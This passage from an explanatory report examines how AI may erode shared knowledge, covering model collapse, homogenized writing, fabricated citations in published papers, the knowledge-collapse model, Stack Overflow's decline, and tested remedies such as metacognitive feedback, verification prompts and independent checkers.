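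The study also measured what people wrote about, not what they believed. Two users who both ask about abortion may disagree about it, and a user who stops asking about the age of the Earth may have found the right answer. These results are weak evidence that AI narrows the topics of conversation, and even weaker evidence that a feedback loop entrenches false beliefs.

### Training on machine-made text

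AI-generated text can also damage AI models when it returns as training data. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models deteriorate when developers train each generation on text from the one before, an effect called model collapse. It happens partly because rare patterns disappear first. Suppose a phrase appears in one human sentence in a thousand, and a model learns from a sample of 1,000 sentences. There is a 37% chance that the phrase is missing from the sample. If it is missing, the model's output probably won't contain it either, and the loss becomes permanent if the next model trains only on that output. Small errors in common patterns can also build up from one generation to the next.

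The main objection is that models are rarely trained this way. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when developers train exclusively on machine-made data, but reports that several studies reduced it by adding machine-made data to the real data instead of replacing it. Suppose each generation adds as much machine-made text as there was human text at the start. After nine generations, only a tenth of the collection is human, but every rare phrase from the original text is still there for the tenth model to learn. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, in a simplified case, errors accumulate if machine-made data completely replaces real data, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively.

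Other results sound much worse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a theoretical study proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. These claims seem to conflict partly because researchers define "collapse" differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes the varying definitions and counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model could meet that definition without getting worse from one generation to the next. Keeping human data seems to prevent the runaway decline, but machine-made text may still be a poor substitute for more human text.

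Developers can also filter the text. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) notes that earlier warnings assumed no filtering, and identifies conditions under which training on checked synthetic data improves a model in the short term. A filter's value depends on which errors it catches, as with people who check an AI's answers. Filtering is easiest where a computer can test the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that existing remedies assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model produced the text or has labels for it. A developer collecting pages from the open web often lacks all three.

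None of this would necessarily stop a particular false claim. When the charity volunteer typed 8% on her website, the figure became part of a human-written page, so a developer who kept all human data would keep it too. A model trained on that page could write in as many styles as before and still give the wrong figure for empty flats.

### More alike, or more wrong?

Suppose ten charities publish estimates of a percentage whose true value is 3%. Working alone, they get figures between 2% and 5%. If they all start using the same assistant's figure, their estimates become identical, and all are correct if that figure is 3% or wrong if it is 8%. If each charity's assistant instead gives the figure that charity hoped for, the estimates may become more varied and less accurate. Homogenization therefore doesn't show whether errors are spreading, although it makes an existing error harder to notice.

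There is good evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers at a computing conference, reviews several earlier experiments. In one, people who wrote with a model produced a less varied set of essays. In another, ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. A larger analysis of 880,000 texts found that writing became more uniform and less complex while its core content stayed the same. Using models from different developers may not help much, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites evidence that style converges even then.

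It is less clear whether ideas converge too. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* argues that homogenization goes deeper than the surface of the text. But in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) compared code from contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to solve data problems, and found that its wording became more alike but no evidence that contestants' approaches did. Contestants try to beat one another, so they may have more reason to look for a new approach than someone writing a routine letter. Measurement is also a problem. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) claims in its title that a common measure of similarity responds first to text length. If so, some texts could look alike mainly because AI made them similar in length.

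In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe how a loss of variety might affect public judgment. If many people use similarly trained models to interpret an issue, they may seem to have been convinced by the evidence when they actually agree because the models share assumptions. A newspaper's rivals can publicly attack its mistakes, but conversations with an AI are private, so a slant that runs through millions of conversations is harder to see. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that some standardization is useful and that companies have reasons to build models with more original ideas. They expect those reasons to be weakest in fields where customers want cautious and consistent language, such as government and law.

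### Invented citations

Errors entering the record are easier to see in scientific references, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes the largest audit of biomedical papers, which Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million papers and flagged 4,046 as fabricated because they couldn't find the titles in any of four databases. The rate rose from about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to about 57 in early 2026.

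Papers that cite invented works are still rare. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), one paper in 277 contained such a reference in early 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. It warns that such audits can mistake a real but unindexed work for an invented one. Topaz and colleagues think AI writing tools are the likely cause of the rise, but don't exclude others, such as companies that sell fake papers.

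The same trend appears in other fields. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers were at the most recent conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked doubtful cases by hand and confirmed only 30 invented references in 14 papers. At the field's main conference, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

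Peer review catches few of these errors. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) followed 2,241 biology preprints that contained references it could not match to any known work, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. This can happen even to an expert. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz said that an AI app he was using to polish a paper inserted a false reference, which passed several rounds of review before an editor noticed it. Publishers are also slow to correct the record. The Decoder reports that they had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

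A fabricated reference can be attached to a true claim. Topaz explains that an author may state a fact and then ask an AI for a source. Even if the fact is right, a reader who looks for the evidence will find nothing. The risk is greater in review articles, which had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers and often inform guidelines for doctors.

These audits firmly establish that AI errors get into published work and mostly stay there, which is the first half of the loop. They provide much less evidence about how often later papers and AI answers repeat those errors. Invented references would become more common even without feedback if more authors used AI each year and checked its output as poorly as before. To measure feedback, researchers would have to track individual fabrications and count how many later papers and AI answers repeat each one. The case of bixonimania,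 the invented disease, comes closer to a complete loop, but it is a single case and was planted.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports that invented references spread through the bibliographic databases that researchers and AI systems rely on. This could eventually make them harder to detect. For example, Topaz's team treated a reference as fabricated only if its title was missing from every database they searched. Once a database lists an invented paper because somebody has cited it, this test will count the paper as real.

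## Does less human effort thin shared knowledge?

Shared knowledge can decline even if nobody publishes an error, because people may stop adding to it. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how this could happen in a theoretical model that has not yet been peer reviewed. They assume that people often learn something of general use while solving their own problems. For example, an engineer might track down a rare software bug mainly to repair her own system, but also learn something that would help other engineers. If an AI gives her the repair directly, she has less reason to investigate, and other engineers lose what she would have found out.

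### How knowledge collapses in the model

In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. A person who makes an effort learns about her own case and adds a little to the general knowledge her community shares. She chooses how much effort to make by weighing the burden against the benefit to her own decision, and ignores the benefit to others. The AI supplies information only about her case. General knowledge goes out of date, as when a new disease appears, so people have to keep renewing it.

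More accurate AI reduces human effort because it already tells people more about their own case. Greater general knowledge increases effort, because symptoms are more useful to someone who understands the disease. A decline in general knowledge can therefore reinforce itself, since people who have less of it make less effort, which leaves the next generation with even less.

Knowledge can fall all the way to zero only if people's effort has an elasticity above 4. The elasticity measures how sharply people change their effort when its payoff changes. If the payoff to a little extra effort falls by 10%, people with an elasticity of 1 reduce their effort by 10%, and people with an elasticity of 4 reduce it by about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴).

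The threshold comes from what happens when general knowledge is very scarce. The effort needed to maintain it is then proportional to the square of the amount left, so if knowledge halves, people need only a quarter of the effort to keep it from shrinking. The effort they make is proportional to knowledge raised to the power of half the elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, their effort falls only to a half, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

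If the elasticity is above 4, a community may have a tipping point. If its general knowledge starts above that point, the knowledge settles at a high level. Otherwise, the knowledge disappears. The tipping point exists in the model even without AI, but more accurate AI raises it and lowers the high level. The two meet at a critical accuracy, beyond which every community loses its general knowledge. If the elasticity is below 4, knowledge still falls as AI improves, but it doesn't reach zero.

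In both cases, people can end up worse off once AI accuracy passes a threshold. Better advice improves decisions directly, but each improvement helps less than the last. Meanwhile, general knowledge becomes scarcer, so each further loss does more harm. The most beneficial accuracy may also be close to the critical level. The formulas put it at more than 80% of that level where collapse is possible and communities pool knowledge very widely.

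Acemoglu and colleagues assume that advice about a person's own case is worthless without general knowledge, so after a collapse in their model, people still receive excellent advice but gain nothing from it. This is a strong assumption, since Hardwig's patient benefits from a correct prescription that he doesn't understand, provided that somebody still has the knowledge behind it. The AI's accuracy also stays fixed in the model while general knowledge shrinks, so the model supports only part of the case for compounding, which also includes the claim that the AI's later answers will get worse.

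### Gradual decline or tipping point

Kallel and El Louadi offer a simplified equation that makes it easier to compare a gradual decline with a collapse:

next period's knowledge = (1 − δ)*G* + λ*e*.

Here *G* is the current stock of shared knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 1, and δ is the share of it that goes out of date each period. The variable *e* is people's average effort, and λ is how much a unit of effort adds to the stock.

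Suppose, with invented numbers, that δ and λ are both 0.1 and that effort is 0.8 regardless of how much people know. Knowledge then stays at 0.8, because 0.08 goes out of date each period and people add 0.08. If AI reduces effort by a quarter, to 0.6, knowledge gradually falls to 0.6 and stays there. If people later return to their old effort, knowledge climbs back to 0.8.

Now suppose effort rises with knowledge, following the formula *e* = *G*² / (*G*² + 0.16). Effort is again 0.8 when knowledge is 0.8, so knowledge can stay at that level. It can also stay at 0.2, where effort is 0.2, but this is a tipping point. Knowledge climbs to 0.8 if it starts just above 0.2 and falls to zero if it starts just below. The table shows what happens if AI reduces effort by the same percentage at every level of knowledge.

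| Reduction in effort | Final level if effort doesn't depend on knowledge | High stable level if effort rises with knowledge | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 15% | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 25% | 0.60 | None (knowledge falls to 0) | None |

The high level and the tipping point meet when the reduction reaches 20%. Beyond that, knowledge collapses wherever it starts.

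Such a collapse would be hard to recognize early. Ten periods after effort falls by a quarter, knowledge is at 0.67 if effort doesn't depend on it and 0.65 if it does, although knowledge eventually levels off at 0.60 in the first case and falls to zero in the second. We therefore couldn't learn much from a few years of falling contributions about whether a collapse was coming.

### Three doubtful assumptions

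Nobody knows whether people's effort responds sharply enough to its payoff for shared knowledge to collapse. Kallel and El Louadi point out that Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure this, and expect the answer to differ between fields. Doctors and lawyers have to keep up their knowledge because of licensing rules, legal liability and their reputations, while a programmer who answers strangers' questions online has no such obligation. Kallel and El Louadi propose to measure how effort changes with AI accuracy. This would help, but it wouldn't show directly whether a field is above the threshold of 4, because that threshold applies to how effort changes with its payoff.

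The basic model also assumes that AI creates no general knowledge. By 2026 this no longer held in every field. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins, and comparable systems in mathematics and weather prediction. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can make discoveries where a computer can check the results, as with formal proofs. In an extension of their model, AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period. General knowledge then never falls to zero, though more accurate personal advice still reduces it.

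In the numerical example, an AI that added just 0.02 to shared knowledge each period would make up for the 25% reduction in effort. Knowledge would stay at 0.8 in both versions, and the tipping point would disappear. Such a contribution is plausible in mathematics, but less so for knowledge that somebody has to collect. An AI can't work out how many of a town's flats are empty if nobody records it.

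People may also put the effort they save into other useful work. An engineer who repairs a bug in ten minutes instead of two hours could spend the time saved on a harder problem and publish what she learns. AI could also help her write up the repair for others. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* suggests that AI could help members of such communities answer a wider range of one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite field studies in which workers with AI completed tasks faster, but note that these studies measured private productivity, not the effect on shared knowledge. They argue that the main mechanism of the model fails if people systematically put the time they save into work that others can learn from.

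Acemoglu and colleagues examined an AI that also helps people pool what they know. Their conclusion holds only if pooling doesn't improve too quickly as personal advice gets better. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a related paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, suggests that AI may not be good at pooling. In its model, an AI that updates too quickly on what people believe can't reliably improve their learning.

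Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that in the knowledge-collapse model, everyone within a generation is identical and generations never overlap. She argues that overlapping generations would change the model's stability results. For example, an older engineer might keep investigating bugs out of habit and teach younger colleagues to do the same, even if AI had reduced the immediate benefit. AI could also weaken this teaching, since a company that relies on it may hire fewer young engineers for her to teach.

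### The decline of Stack Overflow

The best evidence of falling contributions comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly ask and answer questions. The number of new posts a week had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. It then fell to about 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites to estimate how much of this was due to ChatGPT. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users could not officially access ChatGPT, and two were about advanced mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at then. After six months, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. The average fall over the six months was 15%, because people took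 time to adopt ChatGPT.

The researchers consider 25% a lower bound because ChatGPT probably took some activity away from the comparison sites too. The bound holds only if nothing else reduced activity on Stack Overflow in particular at the same time. But posts about the most widely used programming languages fell most, which fits with people asking ChatGPT instead, since it had learned from more text about those languages.

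ChatGPT replaced more than poor questions from beginners. Newcomers and experts reduced their posting by similar amounts, and users' votes on posts hardly changed. If the missing posts had mostly been bad, the average rating of the rest should have risen.

Later data show a much larger fall. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that by November 2025 the number of questions about 30 programming languages was about 80% below what the trend before ChatGPT would have predicted. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 25%, because the study used no comparison sites and extended a two-year trend three years into the future. The 80% may therefore include the effects of other changes.

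Han and colleagues also used an AI model to sort 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The exact shares are uncertain because the researchers validated the AI's labels only on 124 questions that all four human raters agreed on. The raters disagreed about the other 200 questions they labelled, so many of the 54,600 were probably harder to classify than those in the test.

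The share of advanced questions grew, but their number may have fallen. Suppose the number of Python questions also fell to 80% below trend. For every 100 questions expected, only 20 would remain, about 11 of them advanced, compared with 15 before. Advanced questions would then have fallen by more than a quarter, and basic ones by about 96%.

Losing basic questions may not matter much for the archive, since it already answers most of them. It matters more for beginners, because they have traditionally started with easy problems. Losing advanced questions is more worrying for shared knowledge, particularly those about new software that the archive doesn't cover.

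However, programmers may still be working through these problems elsewhere. Kallel and El Louadi note that the discussion could have moved to private chats, companies' internal sites or conversations with AI. It could also have moved to other public sites. Han and colleagues cite earlier research that found no comparable decline on Reddit, and conclude that AI is replacing the production of shared knowledge, not online participation in general. But activity on Reddit might have held up partly because some programmers moved there.

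If the discussion moved to another public site, shared knowledge hasn't shrunk. If it moved into conversations with ChatGPT, a record may still exist, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that such data belong to the AI's owner. OpenAI could use them to improve its models, but other developers and the public couldn't use them.

### People, AI and a shared archive

In Acemoglu and colleagues' basic model, AI reduces what people contribute but writes nothing for others to read. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) models an archive to which both people and AI contribute. It tracks five variables: the archive's size and quality, the AI's skill, people's skill, and the number of questions people ask the AI.

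These variables form several loops. Poor AI text lowers the archive's quality, and an AI trained on a worse archive writes worse text, as in model collapse. People who learn from a poor archive or a poor AI become less skilled, so they contribute less and ask the AI more questions, which produces more AI text. Another loop works in the opposite direction, since developers can use people's questions and feedback to improve the AI. A "gate", representing moderators or reviewers, determines how much AI text enters the archive.

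The table shows five of the nine scenarios Nettasinghe and Zhao simulated. The contribution rates are settings in the model, not shares of the archive.

| Scenario | People's and AI's contribution rates | Accuracy required by the gate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write most and learn mainly from the archive | 0.5, 0.05 | 0.5 | Archive and human skill grow, with slightly lower quality than without AI |
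| AI writes most | 0.05, 0.5 | 0.5 | Quality and AI skill fall; human skill stalls |
| AI writes most and people learn mainly from it | 0.05, 0.5 | 0.5 | Quality and both kinds of skill fall; questions surge |
| People learn mainly from AI, with a stricter gate | 0.25, 0.3 | 0.8 | Quality levels off; both kinds of skill improve |
| AI writes most and people learn mainly from it, with strong feedback | 0.05, 0.5 | 0.5 | AI skill rises while quality falls; human skill stalls |

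In another scenario, a lax gate and very strong feedback produce repeated cycles of boom and bust.

The third scenario is what the case for compounding predicts, but it depends heavily on an assumption about AI accuracy. In the model, the AI's accuracy equals the archive's quality multiplied by a number that depends on the AI's skill. With the values Nettasinghe and Zhao chose, this number is at most about 0.73, so AI text is always worse than the archive it joins. The simulations therefore can't show what would happen if AI contributed good new knowledge. The benefit of a stricter gate is also uncertain, because in that scenario the researchers raised people's contribution rate fivefold and lowered the AI's at the same time.

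They also fitted one of their five equations, which describes the archive's size, to Wikipedia data. They treated the number of new pages each month as the sum of a human part, which depends on the number of active editors, and an AI part, which depends on how many questions people ask AI. After ChatGPT's release, the human coefficient fell from 0.70 to 0.22, and the AI coefficient rose from almost zero to 0.96.

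This is weak evidence that AI now writes much of Wikipedia. Nettasinghe and Zhao had no data on questions to AI, so they used Wikipedia page views instead. The new coefficients show that page creation came to follow page views more closely and the number of editors less closely, which could happen for many reasons. Page views could even fall as people ask AI more questions, if they read its answers instead of visiting Wikipedia. Nettasinghe and Zhao describe the fit as a proof of concept, not a test of cause and effect.

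### Telling erosion from relocation

Counting posts on a single site can't show whether shared knowledge is eroding or has moved elsewhere. Kallel and El Louadi suggest studying teams, companies or regions that get AI assistants at different times, and measuring what people contribute to several public sites at once. They also suggest seeking agreements to study private channels. Researchers should count people who contribute less separately from those who stop altogether, because Kallel and El Louadi think the second group matters more for a collapse.

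Researchers could measure this more directly by tracking problems instead of posts. They could choose several hundred software bugs that first appeared in a given year and check six months later whether any public site had a correct explanation. With users' consent, they could also check whether anyone had solved the bugs in a private conversation with an AI. They would then compare the results with those for equally difficult bugs from before ChatGPT, using old public pages and company records.

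| Public explanations of new problems | Private solutions | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| As common as before, but on other sites | Common or rare | The discussion moved to other public places |
| Rarer | Common | Knowledge moved into private conversations |
| Rarer | Rare | Knowledge is eroding |

The researchers could also test AI assistants on the same bugs each year. Kallel and El Louadi predict that AI answers will eventually get worse in fields where shared knowledge has collapsed, and they regard this as the prediction most likely to prove the theory wrong. But good answers wouldn't rule out all harm. If an AI had learned the solutions from private conversations, it might answer correctly, but a user who doubted the answer would have no public source to check it against.

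## Which remedies work, and on what?

A remedy has to match the point at which errors get through. For example, a reminder to check an answer doesn't help a user who has nothing to check it against. A user's catch rate is the share of answers she checks, *c*, times the share of errors her checks expose, *s*. Practice protects *s*, as do tools that leave her part of the work. Prompts to check may raise *c*. A second checker can catch some of the errors she misses, and records of where claims come from could lower *k*, the number of new errors that each missed error causes.

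### Feedback on how much people hand over

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 adults in the UK practise ten fraction problems and then solve six new ones without AI. Most participants could use an AI assistant during practice. It normally gave only guidance, but supplied the complete answer when someone explicitly asked.

After each practice problem, some participants received metacognitive feedback, which helps people monitor their own thinking. A short AI-written message described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice next time. It did not tell them how much help to request. Other participants earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for nothing more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer.

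| Group | Practice problems on which people requested the answer | Final problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant with points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 10% | 64% |

Across the four groups with an assistant, people who received feedback requested the answer to about 12% of the problems, compared with 16% for the others. They then solved about 66% of the final problems, compared with 60%. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome.

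The evidence for feedback is promising but not strong. Both results pass the preregistered test, in which Maier and colleagues looked only for improvement, but would narrowly fail the more common test for a change in either direction. The gain is also surprisingly large, given that people who received feedback requested on average less than half an answer fewer over the nine problems that counted. Feedback may also have made them pay more attention to the problems they were already solving themselves, or chance may have exaggerated the gain.

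Feedback seems to have worked mainly by interrupting a habit. Without feedback, people who had just requested an answer asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% with feedback. Points made people use the assistant less in general, but didn't make them better at judging which kind of help would be useful. The points had no cash value, so a cash reward might have had more effect.

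People who had the assistant without feedback or points did only slightly worse than people without AI, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because the assistant didn't volunteer answers. Fewer than 40% of that group ever asked for one, whereas 61% of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' repeated fraction experiment said they had mainly sought answers. Making people ask for the answer may be a remedy on its own. To test this, researchers would need to add a group whose assistant gave complete answers by default.

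The final problems came immediately after practice, so the trial can't show whether the benefit lasts. Despite the paper's title, the trial also didn't measure deskilling, because the researchers hadn't first tested how well people could do fractions.

### Study modes

AI companies offer learning modes that rely more on withholding answers. Maier and colleagues list OpenAI's ChatGPT Study Mode, Google's Gemini Guided Learning and Anthropic's Claude Learning Mode, which emphasize guiding questions and support for the student's own reasoning. There is some reason to expect such modes to help, because the tutor version in Bastani's trial harmed later exam results less than an unrestricted chatbot did. But the students in that trial did not choose their version, and a student at home can turn a study mode off.

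Maier and colleagues also warn that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them depend on the system more, and that students may find ways around the restrictions. An independent evaluation of a study mode should therefore compare it with the same company's ordinary assistant, test students some weeks later without either, and record how often they switched to something else. It should report results for weaker students separately, since an average gain could hide a loss among them.

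### Planning before the AI writes

At work, people often want a better document more than they want to become better writers. Kewenig and colleagues tested a planning interface designed for this situation. It made people specify their goals and break down the task before the AI wrote a draft. The comparison group had the same AI and editor but no planning steps. The average brief written with the interface scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group's briefs.

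People took 28 minutes on average to write the first brief with the planning steps and 16 minutes without them. Those who used the steps also rated their mental load higher, at 4.7 out of 10 compared with 4.0, and felt less in control. For the second brief, the researchers removed the steps. Both groups then took about 11 minutes, but people who had used the steps earlier still wrote somewhat better briefs and gave the AI clearer instructions.

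This shows that people can quickly learn to direct an AI better, at least for the next task. Everyone used AI for both briefs, so the study doesn't show whether they write better without it. The only test without AI came three days later, when the researchers asked people what they had written about. Of those who replied, 65% of the planning group could name the topic of the first brief, compared with 46% of the others. Only about half of the participants replied, and remembering a topic is much easier than judging whether a brief is sound.

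An AI model scored the briefs, and its scores agreed only moderately with human raters' scores. But the improvement probably wasn't an artifact of the model's scoring. The raters read 117 of the briefs, and on the 107 used for the comparison, their scores showed a larger advantage for the planning group than the model's did.

A simpler option is to begin the work before opening the AI. Kewenig and colleagues cite research by Zhi and colleagues in which starting this way preserved people's critical thinking and their memory of the material, provided they had enough time. Before asking the assistant, a volunteer at the housing charity could write down roughly what percentage of flats she expects to be empty, then compare her estimate with the assistant's 8%.

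### Prompts and required checks

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether an assistant's interface can make people more cautious. Their 477 participants used an AI assistant that gave them misinformation. The assistant was either more or less conversational, and its interface included no verification feature, a cue about verification, a check that participants had to carry out, or one that was optional.

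People trusted the more conversational assistant more. Using the opportunity to check made the false information seem less credible. Trattner adds that the experiment detected no difference in how much control people felt they had, so requiring people to check doesn't necessarily make them feel that the judgment is their own.

Lower trust was the right response because the assistant was misleading. The experiment doesn't show whether checking would help people tell good answers from bad ones or simply make them doubt both. It also measured only immediate trust and credibility, so it doesn't show whether people could check new claims later without the prompts.

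A reminder to verify information may do little if it requires no action. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an example at once to see which ones affect people's choices. Cues to verify did not make people more likely to do so. People were more likely to check when they already doubted the information, and less likely when its sources seemed highly credible. Knor and colleagues warn that cues could reduce scrutiny. A link labelled "check this answer" might reassure users who never click it.

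Yu et al. (2026) report a more encouraging result from a survey of older Chinese adults. Those who saw screenshots with a set of brief safety cues said they were more likely to verify the information. But people don't always check when they intend to, and the survey didn't measure what participants would do with a real assistant.

Requiring a check is more promising than displaying a reminder, but it would soon become tiresome. If the volunteer asked 20 questions a day and each check took ten minutes, she would spend more than three hours a day checking. The charity could require a check only for figures it planned to publish. That would protect its website, but she might still believe a wrong figure that the charity never published.

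### Practice without AI

People keep a skill only if they use it, so they need to keep doing some of the work themselves. Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. Casner and colleagues found that pilots lose flying skills they seldom practise, which supports the idea but doesn't show how much practice would be enough.

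Aviation rules already require recent practice. In the United States, a pilot must have made at least three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers. This rule ensures that pilots practise those manoeuvres, but not that they can still navigate or recall procedures without help, and these skills are especially likely to fade.

To stay good at finding growths in the bowel without an AI's marks, a doctor would need to practise with the marks switched off, for example on recorded colonoscopies. Medicine relies heavily on continuing education, which many licensing bodies require, but a course on new treatments won't maintain this skill.

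The housing charity could ask its staff to answer one question in ten from the register before they saw the assistant's answer. If they asked 500 questions a year, they would work out 50 answers themselves, which would take just over eight hours. The charity would also learn how often the assistant was wrong. If it erred in 8% of its answers, the staff should find about four errors among the 50. The estimate would be fair if a manager chose the questions at random, but staff who chose their own might pick the easy ones.

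This arrangement is only a suggestion, and one question in ten might be too few. The charity could find out by giving some staff more practice than others and, a few months later, testing how well everyone spots planted errors.

### Delegating the check

A second checker helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first misses. Suppose each misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 4% of errors (20% × 20%) will get past both. If they miss the same errors, 20% will get past both, and the second checker adds nothing.

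Most pairs will fall somewhere in between. If each checker misses a share *m* of errors and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

If each checker misses 20% of errors (*m* = 20%) and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% of errors get past both, three times as many as if the checkers were independent. One can measure the correlation by planting errors. If each checker misses 40 of 200 planted errors, independent checkers would miss about eight of the same ones. If they miss 24 of the same ones, the correlation is 0.5.

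Two AI models may make the same mistakes because their developers trained them on similar text or because both find the same web page. In the housing example, a second assistant that searched the web, even one from another company, could find the charity's page and confirm the 8%. A checker that had to consult the town's register would be more useful, even if it were otherwise weaker.

AI fact-checkers differ in the evidence they use. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims about topics that attract misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited non-credible ones more often on sensitive topics. Developers have since released newer models, but anyone choosing an AI as a checker should still test it on the kind of claim it will judge.

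A bad checker can make an error harder to correct. According to eNCA's *Hey chatbot, is this true?*, many social-media users treated a wrong verdict from xAI's chatbot Grok as evidence that an AI-generated video was real. Without it, some might have remained unsure. The Debrief cites a 2025 analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism in which Grok 3 gave wrong answers to 94% of test questions about identifying news articles. That result covers one older model on one kind of task, so it is weak evidence about AI fact-checkers in general.

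People don't seem to treat an AI's verdict with special suspicion. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared reactions to human and AI fact-checkers that used evidence, pointed to suspicious wording or gave no explanation. According to Penn State's description of the study, people saw AI as objective and accurate but also as lacking human judgment, and these views offset each other.

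A human and an AI can also miss the same errors because of how they work together. The volunteer might catch 80% of errors when she checks alone. If she stops looking whenever a second model approves an answer, every error the model misses will get past her too. If the model also misses 20% of errors, the pair would then miss 20%, even though their abilities are quite different. To benefit from both, the charity would have to make her record her own judgment before she saw the model's.

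Delegation also does not maintain the user's skill. The chatbot that Rani and colleagues tested made people much more accurate on the items they discussed with it, but they did not get detectably better at judging new items alone over the four-week study. This matters for anyone who has to notice when the checker fails, though it may not matter for someone who will always have a reliable one.

### Breaking the wider loops

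Provenance records show where content came from. If ten web pages gave the same figure for empty flats because they had all copied one AI answer, good provenance records would let a reader or a model count them as one source. Marchal and colleagues propose technical provenance systems as part of the infrastructure for trustworthy AI, but do not test whether these systems reduce the spread of errors. The closest test described earlier was a simulation in which language models drifted less after being trained to discount repeated reports.

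A record of who made a file isn't enough, because the volunteer typed the 8% herself and a label could truthfully describe her page as written by a human. The record would also have to show that the figure came from the assistant, so she or her software would have to save that information. According to The Debrief, labels disclosing AI involvement can also mislead readers by making false claims seem more factual, because some people expect machines to be accurate.

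Protected collections of human writing could help developers avoid model collapse, and training experiments support keeping human text in the data. But an old archive doesn't contain current facts, such as how many flats are empty this year, so someone has to keep collecting new information. The archive will also preserve human errors.

Marchal and colleagues also propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience, but this idea hasn't been tested in a trial either. In the same spirit, a town might keep a small team that counts empty flats and checks the register without AI, so that other people's figures could always be compared with theirs. The town would see the expense every year, but might not see the benefit clearly until the AI made a serious mistake.

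Rewards for public contributions address a different problem. People who use AI to find an answer have less reason to share what they learn. In the earlier numerical model where effort rises with knowledge, AI cut people's effort by a quarter and shared knowledge fell from 0.8 to zero. A reward that raised the remaining effort by 10% would let knowledge settle at about 0.51, and one that raised it by a third would restore the original 0.8. But if knowledge had already fallen below 0.31, the smaller reward would be too late to stop the decline.

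These figures estimate the effect a reward would need to have, but they don't show that any real reward would have it. Stack Overflow already gave users points for answers that others found helpful, and contributions still fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. Money might attract more answers, but some people would probably collect it by posting AI-written ones, so a site would have to pay for accuracy or novelty instead of volume. Judging accuracy would again require skilled checkers.

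### Will people choose the easier tool?

Many people avoid effort even when better work could earn them money. Kewenig and colleagues offered a £20 bonus for each brief ranked in the top five, but 40% of participants pasted a large part of the task's wording into the AI when writing their second brief. Previous use of the planning interface made only a modest difference: 37% of those who had used it did this, compared with 44% of the others. People also rated the AI as less helpful when it made them plan, so many would probably turn such an interface off.

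The objection applies less to feedback. The assistant in Maier and colleagues' trial never refused to give the answer, so users had less reason to look for another assistant. People who received feedback also didn't report more mental effort than those who had only the assistant. Maier and colleagues propose showing this feedback by default in ordinary assistants, which would reach people who never select a study mode.

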